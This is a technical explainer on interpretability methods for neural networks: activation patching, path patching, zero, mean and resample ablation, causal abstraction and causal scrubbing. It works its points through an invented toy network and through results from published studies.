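# Activation patching, path patching and ablation as interchange interventions

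## Replacing a network's internal values: the operations and a worked example

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by what happens inside it. A neural network takes in numbers that encode an input, such as a sentence. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones before, and the last layer produces a prediction. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. A component is any part of the network whose activation they can replace, such as a single neuron, an entire layer, or an attention head, which moves information between word positions in a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models). A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

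To find a circuit, a researcher has to know which activations the behaviour depends on, and reading the activations is a poor guide to this. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To find where the model stored the relation between two words, such as the fact that every elm is a tree, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a given fact off an activation. The probes worked well at 34 of the 36 places they tested. This result doesn't show which of those places the model's judgements depend on, because an activation can carry a fact that nothing later in the network uses.

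To test whether a component matters, researchers run the network, replace that component's activation with another value, let the rest of the computation proceed as usual, and check whether the output changes. If it does, the component mattered, at least for the difference between the old value and the new one. Most of the disagreement in this area is about what the new value should be.

### A network as a causal model

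We can describe this operation with the mathematics of causation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. A neural network fits this definition because each activation is a variable, and its rule is the layer's computation, typically a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear function. Networks are much easier to intervene on than the systems that causal models usually describe. Nobody can set one variable of an economy to an exact value while holding everything upstream of it still, but in a network this takes a few lines of code.

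A hard intervention fixes one or more variables to constants. Each constant replaces the rule that normally computes that variable. Everything upstream of the variable stays the same, and the network recomputes everything downstream using the usual rules. Feeding the network an input is a hard intervention on the input variables.

The researcher partly chooses which variables the model has. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) point out in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that one can draw the same computation at different levels of detail, by merging several nodes into one or splitting one into several. For example, a researcher may treat a layer as a single variable or as thousands of separate neurons.

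A network small enough to work through by hand makes all this easier to follow. The one below is invented for illustration and comes from no published paper, and the same goes for every number worked out from it. It has two inputs, a and b, where b is −2 or 4, equally often. The rest is:

```
h = b
g = ReLU(h − 1)
o = a + |h| + g
```

ReLU is a standard nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The variable h copies b. The output o depends on h directly through the absolute value |h| and indirectly through g. When a = 0, setting b = −2 gives h = −2, g = 0 and an output of 2, while setting b = 4 gives h = 4, g = 3 and an output of 7. These are the intact network's only outputs when a = 0.

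### Copying a value from another run

The new value can come from the same component on a different input. The input the network is running on is called the base input, and the one that supplies the new value is called the source input. Setting chosen variables to the values they take on a source input is called an interchange intervention, or "activation patching" in the narrow sense.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the routine with landmarks. The researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with the corresponding saved one, and checks how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Repeating this for every layer shows where the landmark matters. The two prompts share a language and grammar, so patching a component that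 handles only those will have no effect. Other source prompts can trace other information. An Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the prompt's language, and a pair of prompts that differ only in "city" and "country" would show which parts of the model determine the fact it recalls about the Colosseum.

In the toy network, let b = 4 be the base and b = −2 the source. Replacing h with −2 changes the output from 7 to 2, because b affects the output only through h. Replacing only g changes g from 3 to 0 and the output from 7 to 4, because |h| is still 4.

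Experiments often use a clean input, on which the network shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted input, on which it does not. A researcher can put corrupted values into a clean run to see which patches disrupt the behaviour, or put clean values into a corrupted run to see which restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising. If the input with b = 4 is the clean one, noising g lowers the output from 7 to 4, and denoising g raises it from 2 to 5. The effect is 3 both times because the output in this example is the sum of its parts.

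Noising and denoising do not always agree like this. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that works only when A and B both have their clean values, as in an AND gate. Noising either A or B breaks C, so noising one component at a time will identify all three. Denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two, as in an OR gate, denoising either A or B restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other is enough. Noising is usually described as a test of whether a component is necessary, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. A positive result on one test does not imply a positive result on the other.

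Behavior like an OR gate's also occurs in real networks. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". A few heads copied the correct name to the output. Disabling all of them together reduced the model's preference for the correct name by only 5%, because other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so.

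### Where the tools came from

The oldest precursor of these methods is the lesion study, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the abilities lost when it is damaged. Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe ablation as the same kind of experiment on a network.

Patching between two inputs has a separate origin in causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect runs through an intermediate variable. In a standard example from Judea Pearl, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on their illness. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. Replacing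 "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man", and recorded how far the ratio moved. For the direct effect, they changed the word and held the neuron at its old value. They could compute these effects exactly because a network can be run both ways on the same sentence, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. In GPT-2 small, on a set of sentences about gender and occupations, changing ten heads together had as much effect as changing all 144.

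The indirect effect is already an interchange intervention, though the term came the same year from Geiger and colleagues, in the BERT study with the 36 probes. They wrote a small algorithm for the task and used it to predict how each swap of activations should affect BERT's answer. At one promising location they tried every pair of examples, about seven million swaps. They found four groups of examples, the largest with 98 members, within which the model's answer always matched the algorithm's prediction. They acknowledged that the method had no formal grounding yet. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) supplied one by tying the method to the theory of causal abstraction, which states when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. The paper illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. If one activation holds the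 sum of the first two, then running the network on 1, 2 and 3 with that activation replaced by its value on 4, 5 and 6 should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

A second line of work started from circuits. According to the 2025 survey by Geiger and colleagues, resample ablation goes back to Chan and colleagues, who proposed causal scrubbing in 2022. This test replaces activations with values from other, randomly drawn inputs and measures how much of the network's performance remains. The same year, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. Ordinary patching changes what a component passes to everything downstream, whereas path patching changes only what one attention head passes to certain others, to separate its direct influence from its influence through intermediaries. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then extended the idea from a single sending head to any set of paths from input to output.

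Because the technique has so many origins, its terminology is inconsistent. Heimersheim and Nanda list "interchange intervention", "causal tracing", "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis" as other names for activation patching. Some other researchers use "activation patching" only for the interchange operation, while others use it for any change to an activation. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues proposed keeping "activation patch" as a loose, broad term for interventions on a network's hidden activations and reserving "interchange intervention" for the exact operation on a causal model.

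### Ablation: four choices of replacement value

Patching from a chosen source replaces one piece of information with another, while ablation is meant to remove whatever information the activation carries about the current input. Ablation methods differ only in the replacement value. Here, h(x) is the activation of a component on the base input x, and D is a reference set of inputs.

- Zero ablation: h ← 0
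- Mean ablation: h ← the average of h(x′) over all x′ in D
- Resample ablation: h ← h(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D
- Gaussian noise: h ← h(x) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

Zero ablation effectively deletes the component. It needs no reference set, but zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, which is one reason some researchers prefer the mean.

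Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference set D and keeps what is constant, so D need not be (and sometimes should not be) the set on which the behaviour occurs. In Wang and colleagues' sentences about Mary and John, one name always appears twice, and the model uses the repetition to find the answer. Averaging over these sentences would have kept the information that some name was repeated, so they instead averaged over sentences with three different names. They did this separately for each sentence template, to keep the grammar while removing the repetition.

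People also use the term "mean ablation" for a method that averages the inputs instead of the activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list this option, which runs the network on the average input and gives the unimportant components the values they take there. The two methods can give different results. In the toy network g is 0 or 3, so its mean is 1.5, but on the average input b = 1 the value of g is ReLU(0) = 0. With a = 0 and b = 4, the output is 5.5 if g is replaced with its mean and 4 if it is replaced with its value on the average input.

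Resample ablation is an interchange intervention with a randomly chosen source input. When the source is a deliberately corrupted version of the base prompt, the intervention is the same as noising.

Adding noise differs from the other operations because the replacement still contains the original value. For a given input and a given draw of ε, the replacement is a constant, so the intervention is still a hard one. The best-known use of noise is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. The researcher adds noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words at the network's input, to produce a corrupted run. The researcher then puts clean activations back into that run one at a time, so the experiment as a whole is a case of denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that the method had fallen out of use, partly because the result depends so much on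 the noise level. With slightly less noise than in the original work, the model could still find the right answer.

Researchers also use ablation to measure what a circuit does by itself. A circuit is only part of a network, so running it requires deciding what the rest should contribute. Wang and colleagues defined their circuit's output as the output of the full model with every attention head outside the circuit mean-ablated. Measured this way, the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the model's average preference for the correct name. That percentage depends on both the circuit and the ablation.

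The toy network shows how much the choice can matter. We keep a = 0 and b = 4, so the intact output is 7, and ablate h. The mean of h is 1, halfway between −2 and 4.

| Operation on h | h | g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample ablation, source b = −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Resample ablation, averaged over random sources | −2 or 4 | 0 or 3 | 4.5 |

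Measuring the importance of h by the drop in the output would give 7, 6, 5 or 2.5 for the same component on the same input. The last figure is low because half of the random sources have b = 4, the same as the base, and change nothing. Gaussian noise could give almost any answer. If ε is small, the output is 7 + 2ε, which averages 7, so h appears not to matter unless one also checks how much the output varies between runs.

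When a = 0, the intact network never outputs 0 or 1, whatever b is, because h is never 0 or 1. Zero and mean ablation therefore put the network into states that no input produces. Resampling h cannot do that here, because h takes both −2 and 4 in the intact network. The average of 4.5 is not an output of the intact network either, but it is an average of two outputs that are, 2 and 7.

Using real replacement values does not fully protect against this, though. Patching g alone gave an output of 4, which the intact network also never produces. In the intact network, g = 0 occurs, but never together with h = 4.

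Mean ablation gives 1 and averaged resampling gives 4.5, even though both use the same two values of h. Mean ablation averages the values and runs the network once, while averaged resampling runs the network on each value and averages the outputs. The two results would be equal if the output were a straight-line function of h. They differ because |h| and ReLU each have a bend, and the two actual values of h lie on opposite sides of it.

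## How causal abstraction treats zero, mean and resample ablation

To test an explanation of a network with the theory of causal abstraction, researchers write it as a simple causal model, called the high-level model. In an interchange analysis, they make interchange interventions on the network and matching ones on the high-level model, and check whether the two give the same output. The share of interventions on which they do is the interchange intervention accuracy. This approach suits activation patching and path patching because both take their replacement values from other runs of the same network. Among the common ablations, only resample ablation always does so. Zero and mean ablation are hard interventions because they hold a component at a constant, but often no input would give the component that value. Geiger and colleagues therefore bring ablation into the theory separately,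 using a high-level model with an on/off switch for "ablated". This covers every kind of ablation, but an explanation has to meet a much weaker standard than in an interchange analysis.

### Which ablations are interchange interventions

An interchange intervention sets a component h to h(s), its value on some source input s. Setting h to a constant c is therefore an interchange intervention if and only if some input s gives h(s) = c. Resample ablation always meets this condition, because the researcher gets c by running the network on s.

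In the toy network, h never equals 0 or its mean, 1, so neither zero nor mean ablation of h is an interchange intervention. But g is always 0 or 3, so zero-ablating g is the same as patching in its value from an input with b = −2. With a = 0 and b = 4, both give an output of 4.

In real networks, zero-ablating a single ReLU neuron is usually an interchange intervention, because the neuron outputs exactly zero on many inputs. An attention head outputs a long list of numbers, and it is unlikely that any input makes all of them zero, so zero-ablating a head is probably not an interchange intervention.

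Whether zero ablation counts as an interchange intervention can also depend on how the researcher divides the network into variables. An interchange intervention may have several targets, each with its own source input. In a layer of a thousand ReLU neurons, each neuron might output zero on some input, though no input makes them all output zero at once. Setting the whole layer to zero is then an interchange intervention with up to a thousand sources if each neuron is its own variable, but not if the layer is a single variable, because no one input produces all the zeros. The difference matters when the researcher wants to match the layer to a variable in a high-level model. An interchange analysis gives high-level values only to joint settings that a single input produces, so the zeroed layer would have no high-level counterpart.

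Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, sort ablations by a different criterion. They call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the current input, and partial if it is not. They also propose an ablation of their own, optimal ablation, which sets the component to whichever constant damages the model's performance least. The two classifications cut across each other:

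| Operation | Replacement for h(x) | Interchange intervention? | Total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Only if some input gives 0 | Yes |
| Mean ablation | Average of h over D | Only if some input gives that average | Yes |
| Optimal ablation | Least damaging constant | Only if some input gives that constant | Yes |
| Resample ablation | h(s), with s drawn at random | Always | Yes |
| Patching from a corrupted copy of x | h(s), with s made from x | Always | No |
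| Gaussian noise | h(x) + ε | Almost never | No |

The corrupted copy counts as partial because it shares most of its words with x, so its activations can contain some information about x.

In an earlier preprint, Geiger and colleagues proposed using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. The journal version drops this proposal, which is better because many researchers would call zeroing an attention head an activation patch, though it is almost certainly not an interchange intervention.

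### Ablation as a switch in a high-level model

To compare a network with a high-level model, the theory uses two maps. The map τ translates a complete state of the network, meaning the value of every variable, into a complete state of the high-level model. The map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the network if the following holds for every intervention i that ω covers:

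```
τ(state of the network after i) = state of the high-level model after ω(i)
```

For ablation, Geiger and colleagues use a high-level model with three variables. X is the input, Y is the output, and Z is 1 if the researcher has ablated the component and 0 otherwise. Y depends on both X and Z, which do not affect each other.

They apply it first to concept erasure, where a researcher ablates a component to remove information about some concept C. If C is "dog" and the network captions images, the researcher expects wrong captions for pictures with dogs in them and normal captions for everything else. A function A_C records the expected bad outputs. It is a partial function, defined only on the inputs that the erasure should affect. The rule for the output is then:

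```
Y = A_C(x)                         if Z = 1 and A_C is defined at x
    the network's usual output     otherwise
```

The two maps are:

```
τ:  X = the network's input
    Y = the network's output
    Z = 0 if the component has the value this input normally gives it,
        1 otherwise

ω:  set the input to x      →  set X to x
    ablate the component    →  set Z to 1
```

The ablation can be zero ablation, mean ablation, or a projection that removes only the part of an activation vector that seems to encode the concept. A hard intervention replaces a variable's usual rule with a constant. Projection modifies the rule instead, so the result still varies with the input, and the theory allows this kind of intervention too.

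Sub-circuit analysis tests whether a circuit can perform a behaviour without the rest of the network. The researcher cuts every connection outside the circuit and sends fixed ablation values along the cut connections. A partial function B gives the output that the circuit should produce on each input of the task:

```
Y = the network's usual output     if Z = 0
    B(x)                           if Z = 1 and B is defined at x
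    ⊥                              if Z = 1 and B is not defined at x
```

The symbol ⊥ is a placeholder for inputs outside the task. τ sets Z to 0 when every component that receives a cut connection has its normal value. The map ω sends the whole cutting operation to Z = 1 and covers only inputs on which B is defined.

This last restriction makes the two claims differ in strength. A claim of concept erasure implies that the ablated network treats unaffected inputs exactly as before, while a sub-circuit claim covers only inputs from its task. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads could output nonsense on every text that is not about Mary and John, and a sub-circuit claim about them would still hold.

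Geiger and colleagues conclude that an ablation study can investigate whether a network uses a concept but does not describe how. This is because the high-level model has a variable for whether the concept has been erased, but none for the concept itself or the values it can take. If ablating a component ruins the captions of dog pictures, the component might carry the breed, the dog's position, or just the fact that there is an animal in the picture. To tell these apart, a researcher could patch in the component's value from a picture of a poodle and see whether the caption of a terrier changes to "poodle".

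Ablation can't even reliably show whether the network uses something unless the output changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model that behaves like an OR gate, where patching any one of several components flips the decision but ablating any one of them has no effect. The paper ablates by editing weights instead of activations, but redundancy causes the same problem for both. In its model, the effect of a patch depends on how much a component's signal differs between the two inputs, while the effect of an ablation depends on how strong the signal is on one of them. Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other.

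The three-variable model also belongs to a looser class of abstraction than the models people test with interchange interventions. Those models require an alignment that assigns each high-level variable its own part of the network, with no overlap. Z cannot have its own part because τ must use both the component and the input to determine whether the component has its normal value, and the input already belongs to X. Ablation is therefore a special case of causal abstraction only in the broad sense of an exact transformation.

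### Two tests of the construction

Neither of the following tests appears in the paper, but both follow from its definitions.

The first concerns when the researcher writes down A_C. The definition allows this to happen after the experiment. Suppose the researcher zero-ablates h in the toy network, sees that the output is always a, and then defines A_C(a, b) = a. The high-level model now agrees with the network perfectly because A_C was copied from the results. The same procedure gives the right outputs for any component of any network, as long as the replacement is a fixed constant. This includes a component that nothing downstream uses, for which A_C is the usual output.

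An abstraction of this kind therefore has content only if someone predicts the degraded behaviour. Geiger and colleagues' dog example has content because they tie A_C to the concept. The prediction that captions of dog pictures will go wrong and all others will stay the same could turn out to be false. A vague prediction, such as "performance will fall", is weak because damaging a network almost anywhere can make it perform worse. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image-processing network, offers a baseline by comparing the effect of an ablation with that of an arbitrary change of equal size at the same location. A predicted loss of ability should at least be one that such a change would not also cause.

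The second test shows an inconsistency between τ and ω. The map τ sets Z to 0 or 1 based on the component's value, whereas ω sets Z to 1 whenever the researcher ablates. These disagree if the replacement equals the component's normal value. If b = 4 in the toy network and the researcher resamples h from another input with b = 4, ω gives Z = 1 because the researcher ablated h. But h is still 4, so τ gives Z = 0, and the equation for an exact transformation fails even though the output is the same on both sides. With two equally likely values of b, this happens in half of all draws.

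Zero ablation can have the same problem. When b = −2, g is already 0, so zero-ablating g changes nothing and τ again indicates that no ablation took place.

In concept erasure, ω covers every input, including the source input of any interchange intervention. When the network runs on that source input, the replacement equals the normal value, so the construction, read strictly, is never exact for an interchange intervention. It can be exact only for replacement values that no input produces, such as h = 0 in the toy network. Geiger and colleagues state that the transformation is exact precisely when the ablation produces the degraded behaviour, but this needs an exception for replacement values that some input produces.

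The fault is easy to fix by comparing only the outputs and ignoring Z. Geiger and colleagues do this when they extend the model to causal scrubbing, where they measure the share of runs in which the network and the high-level model give the same output. But the abstraction then amounts to the experiment's result, that the ablated network produced the predicted outputs. The formal version still helps with comparisons, since a share of matching outputs is the same kind of number as interchange intervention accuracy.

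This repair does not solve a further problem with random resampling. With a = 0 and b = 4, resampling h gives an output of 2 or 7, depending on the source. Z records that an ablation took place but not which value was inserted, so the high-level model has only one value of Y for this input when Z = 1 and can match at most one of these outputs. This is harmless, and even useful, for sub-circuit analysis, which claims that the output stays the same whichever source the researcher draws. For concept erasure, it means that a single function A_C cannot describe the effect of resampling unless the choice of source makes no difference.

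### Mean ablation against averaged resampling

The toy network gave an output of 1 under mean ablation and 4.5 under averaged resampling. In general, let y be the activation to replace, x everything else that affects the output, and f(x, y) the output. Mean ablation gives f(x, E[y]) and averaged resampling gives E[f(x, y)], where E is the average over y drawn from the reference set.

The two are equal if f is affine in y, meaning a constant plus a linear function. Otherwise, a second-order expansion around the mean μ = E[y] gives the approximate size of the gap:

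```
f(x, y) ≈ f(x, μ) + ∇f · (y − μ) + ½ (y − μ)ᵀ H (y − μ)

E[f(x, y)] − f(x, μ) ≈ ½ tr(H Σ)
```

Here ∇f is the slope of f at μ, H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature), Σ is the covariance of y, which measures how much y varies over the reference set, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The slope term disappears because y − μ averages to zero. The gap is therefore large when the activation varies a lot and the rest of the network curves in the directions in which it varies.

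If the toy network's output were a + h², the formula would be exact. The variance of h is 9 and the second derivative is 2, so the predicted gap is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9. With a = 0, averaged resampling gives (4 + 16)/2 = 10 and mean ablation gives 1² = 1, so the actual gap is also 9.

The formula does not work for the toy network, because |h| and ReLU are straight lines apart from one sharp bend each. Their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the bends, where they do not exist. The average of |h| is 3 but its value at the mean is 1, and the average of g is 1.5 but its value at the mean is 0, so the total gap is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The expansion is a guide only for smooth functions and moderate variation.

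The notation comes from a discussion of the post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, where one commenter described mean ablation and a single resample as approximations of E[f(x, y)] that take little compute. A single resample is correct on average but noisy, since its result depends on the source. Mean ablation avoids this noise but is off by the gap above, which more data won't remove.

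In practice, researchers estimate the mean from a limited number of inputs, so their ablation falls between resample and mean ablation. The average of n random activations has covariance Σ/n, so under the same approximation the expected output differs from that of true mean ablation by ½ tr(HΣ)/n. Setting n = 1 gives resample ablation. In the toy network, averaging two draws gives h = −2, 1 or 4 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The expected output is then 2.75, compared with 4.5 for one draw and 1 for the exact mean.

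The post reports what may be the same effect in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The circuit's score rose as the average included more prompts, and it matched the published 87% when the average included only about four. The post's explanation is that an average over a few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while an average over many only destroys the information.

The post also reports a larger difference for a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation gave 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, because it biased the model towards one particular wrong sport. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the current input, from spoofing, the insertion of false information about it. Deletion alone seems to explain the 33%, and spoofing seems to explain the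 further drop to 0%.

I would attribute that drop to the sources always disagreeing with the prompt, not to curvature. If the sources had come equally from all three sports, about a third would have carried the right answer, and the average accuracy under resampling would presumably also have been near 33%.

Even when f is affine, the two ablations can give different scores, because a score is usually not an affine function of the output. Suppose the score is the squared distance from some target t. Then

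```
E[(f(x, y) − t)²] = (f(x, μ) − t)² + Var f(x, y)
```

so averaged resampling reports more damage than mean ablation by exactly the variance of the output. Only a metric that is itself affine in the output, such as the difference between two output scores, avoids this.

Li and Janson's measurements on GPT-2 small fit the pattern. They ablated attention heads and other blocks one at a time, on the sentences about Mary and John, and compared the other methods with optimal ablation. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling, and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Resampling typically did more damage than mean ablation. They also prove that no total ablation can do less damage than optimal ablation. The expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under constant replacements, so it cannot be lower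 than the loss under the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses.

These results are from 2024 and concern small models, but the problem persists. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that affect the outcome and that researchers often leave unstated.

### What happens if the network stores the same value differently

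We can also compare the ablations by asking whether their results depend on the format in which the network stores a value. (This argument, too, is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.) Suppose we rebuild a network so that it stores k = φ(h) instead of h, where φ is a bijection, so each value of h has its own value of k. Every later step first converts k back into h, so the new network gives the same output as the old one on every input.

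Geiger and colleagues call such a change a bijective translation, and they treat the two networks as equivalent descriptions of the same causal system. If an ablation measures something about that system, it ought to give the same result on both. Whether it does depends on the value of h that the later steps recover:

- Resample ablation stores φ(h(s)), and the later steps recover h(s). The result is the same for every bijection.
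- Mean ablation stores the average of φ(h), and the later steps recover φ⁻¹(E[φ(h)]). This equals E[h] if φ is affine, but not in general.
- Zero ablation stores 0, and the later steps recover φ⁻¹(0). This equals 0 only if φ(0) = 0.

The table shows the toy network's output for a = 0 and b = 4 under two such recodings.

| Stored value | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation, source b = −2 |
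|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| h + 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| h³ | 0 | about 5.07 | 2 |

Adding 2 changes the result of zero ablation from 0 to 2. The stored value h + 2 is always 0 or 6, so setting it to 0 is now an interchange intervention with b = −2 as the source. Recoding preserves the distinction between realised and unrealised values, because φ maps realised values to realised values, but it changes which point the number zero refers to.

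How much this argument matters for zero and mean ablation depends on which recodings could plausibly occur. Ordinary layers can easily shift a value, since one layer can add a constant that the next subtracts without changing the network's behavior, but they cannot easily store the value's cube instead. The argument is therefore stronger against zero ablation than against mean ablation, whose effect is unchanged by any shift, rotation or rescaling that a linear layer can undo. Zero ablation is easiest to justify for the output of a single ReLU neuron, where zero means that the neuron is off and a shifted value would no longer be the output of a ReLU.

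Researchers who use zero ablation are often aware of the problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments, but notes that zero is "an arbitrary value to the model" and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. The paper therefore repeats the experiments with mean ablation. This is a sensible precaution, because shifting the activations cannot affect the mean-ablation results.

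Gaussian noise is in some ways more fragile than zero or mean ablation. Adding noise of a fixed size gives the same result after the stored values are shifted or rotated, but if they are made ten times larger, the noise is ten times smaller relative to them. Optimal ablation, like resampling, gives the same result under any bijection of the stored values, because the constant is chosen by its effect on the output. Resampling is therefore not the only ablation with this invariance, and the invariance doesn't determine which inputs the replacement values should come from.

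## The case for resampling

The main argument for resampling starts from what it means to say that a component does not matter. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considers several readings of this claim. The literal reading is that nothing later in the network uses the component's activation. If that were true, a researcher could replace the activation with an enormous number without changing the model's output, but in practice this would wreck the output. Redwood prefers a weaker reading, in which the behaviour does not depend on any information the activation carries about the current input. Later layers may still need the activation to stay in its usual range and vary as it usually does.

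Resample ablation is the experiment that fits this reading. Over many draws, it preserves the distribution of the component's activations and removes only their dependence on the current input. Zero and mean ablation also change the distribution, so they test whether a slightly different network, one without the component, would behave the same way.

### Three objections to zero and mean ablation

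*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier version of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives three examples of how this difference can mislead.

First, replacing an activation with zero or its mean can take it outside its normal distribution. Suppose a component's activation is a pair of numbers, and we plot the pair for each input as a cross. Both zero and the average of the crosses may lie in an empty part of the plot, where the network was never trained to behave sensibly. Zero is a little easier to defend if the training used dropout, which switches off random activations so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Even then, we rarely know how the network copes internally with a missing activation.

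The second is that the effect on measured performance can be arbitrary. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a number, run on data where one of its components is unimportant. Setting that component to its mean happens to make the model's guesses larger. This makes the guesses worse if they were already too high, so the component looks useful, and better if they were too low, so it looks harmful.

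An invented formula shows how this can happen. Let the output be u + 1 − m², where m is −1 or 1 equally often. Since m² is always 1, the intact output is always u, and m has no effect on it. Mean ablation sets m to its mean, 0, which changes the output to u + 1. If the correct answer is u − 1, this raises the squared error from 1 to 4, and if it is u + 1, this lowers the error from 1 to 0. Resampling m leaves the output at u in both cases.

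The third is that zero and mean ablation remove variation that the model relies on. Chan and colleagues imagine a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. It normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean output is zero, zero and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropout, so the model switches to M3 and M2 seems not to matter. Resampling gives M2 an ordinary value from a different input, so the model keeps using M2 and performs much worse.

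In the dropout example, zero ablation correctly shows that the model can work without M2. It is wrong only about what the model uses when nothing is missing. Researchers who propose an explanation of how a model works are usually trying to describe the latter, so the example favours resampling for testing explanations.

### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Most explanations say what some components represent, as well as which components don't matter. Redwood's running example is a network that receives three numbers and predicts whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents the same for the second, D represents whether at least one of them is, and C is irrelevant.

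Under this hypothesis, C can take its value from any other input, while A can take its value only from an input that matches on whether the first number is greater than 3. For example, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so swapping A between them should change nothing. Redwood Research treats an interpretability hypothesis as a specification of which activations can be resampled without affecting the behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps at once and measures how well the network still performs.

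Geiger and colleagues write the algorithm as a recursive interchange intervention, in which the replacement values come from runs that also contain replacements. A map δ assigns parts of the network to variables of the high-level model. C now stands for the set of important connections: the connection from G to H is in C if the variable assigned to G feeds into the variable assigned to H. Lightly reworded, the algorithm is:

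```
Scrub(b, targets):
 1  values ← {}
 2  for each H in targets:
 3      if H is an input variable:
 4          add H's value on b to values
 5          go on to the next H
 6      parents ← {}
 7      for each G that feeds into H outside C:
 8          draw any source s at random
 9          add Scrub(s, {G}) to parents
10      if δ assigns H a high-level variable:
11          draw a source s that gives this variable
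            the same value as b does
12          add Scrub(s, {every G that feeds into H
            through C}) to parents
13      compute H from parents and add it to values
14  return values
```

The researcher calls Scrub with a base input b and the network's output as the target, and the algorithm works backwards from the output. Lines 3 to 5 stop the recursion at the input. Connections that should not matter can take their values from any source (lines 7 to 9). For the important connections, the source must have the same value as b for the high-level variable assigned to H (lines 10 to 12). Line 13 then applies H's usual rule to the replaced values. Lines 9 and 12 call the algorithm again, so these steps repeat at every earlier layer.

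In the toy network, let a = 0 and consider the hypothesis that h matters to the output but g does not. With b = 4 as the base, h must come from a source that gives it the same value, so it stays at 4. But g can come from any source, so it is 0 or 3. The scrubbed output is then 4 or 7, while the intact output is 7. With b = −2 as the base, the scrubbed output is 2 or 5, while the intact output is 2.

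Real hypotheses need many more sources. Redwood tested a hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, and a single run combined up to 51 inputs. The algorithm also follows every path from the output to the input separately, so its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

### How much of the performance survives

Redwood reports the result as the percentage of loss recovered, where the loss measures how wrong the network's answers are:

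```
loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_intact)
```

L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means the scrubbed network has the same average loss as the intact one. A score of 0% means it does no better than if its answers were unrelated to the inputs.

To compute the score for the toy network, suppose the correct answers are its intact outputs, 2 and 7, and loss is mean squared error. L_intact is then 0. Shuffling puts half the answers off by 5, so L_random is 12.5. Under the hypothesis that g does not matter, half the scrubbed outputs are off by 3, so L_scrubbed is 4.5 and the score is 64%.

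That is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that ignored b and always answered 4.5 would have a loss of 6.25 and score 50%. Redwood acknowledges that its baseline is worse than a sensible guess made without any information, but chose it so that the hypothesis that the output is unrelated to the input would score exactly zero. The percentage can also be negative or exceed 100%, and Chan and colleagues recommend using it to compare losses, not as a meaningful fraction.

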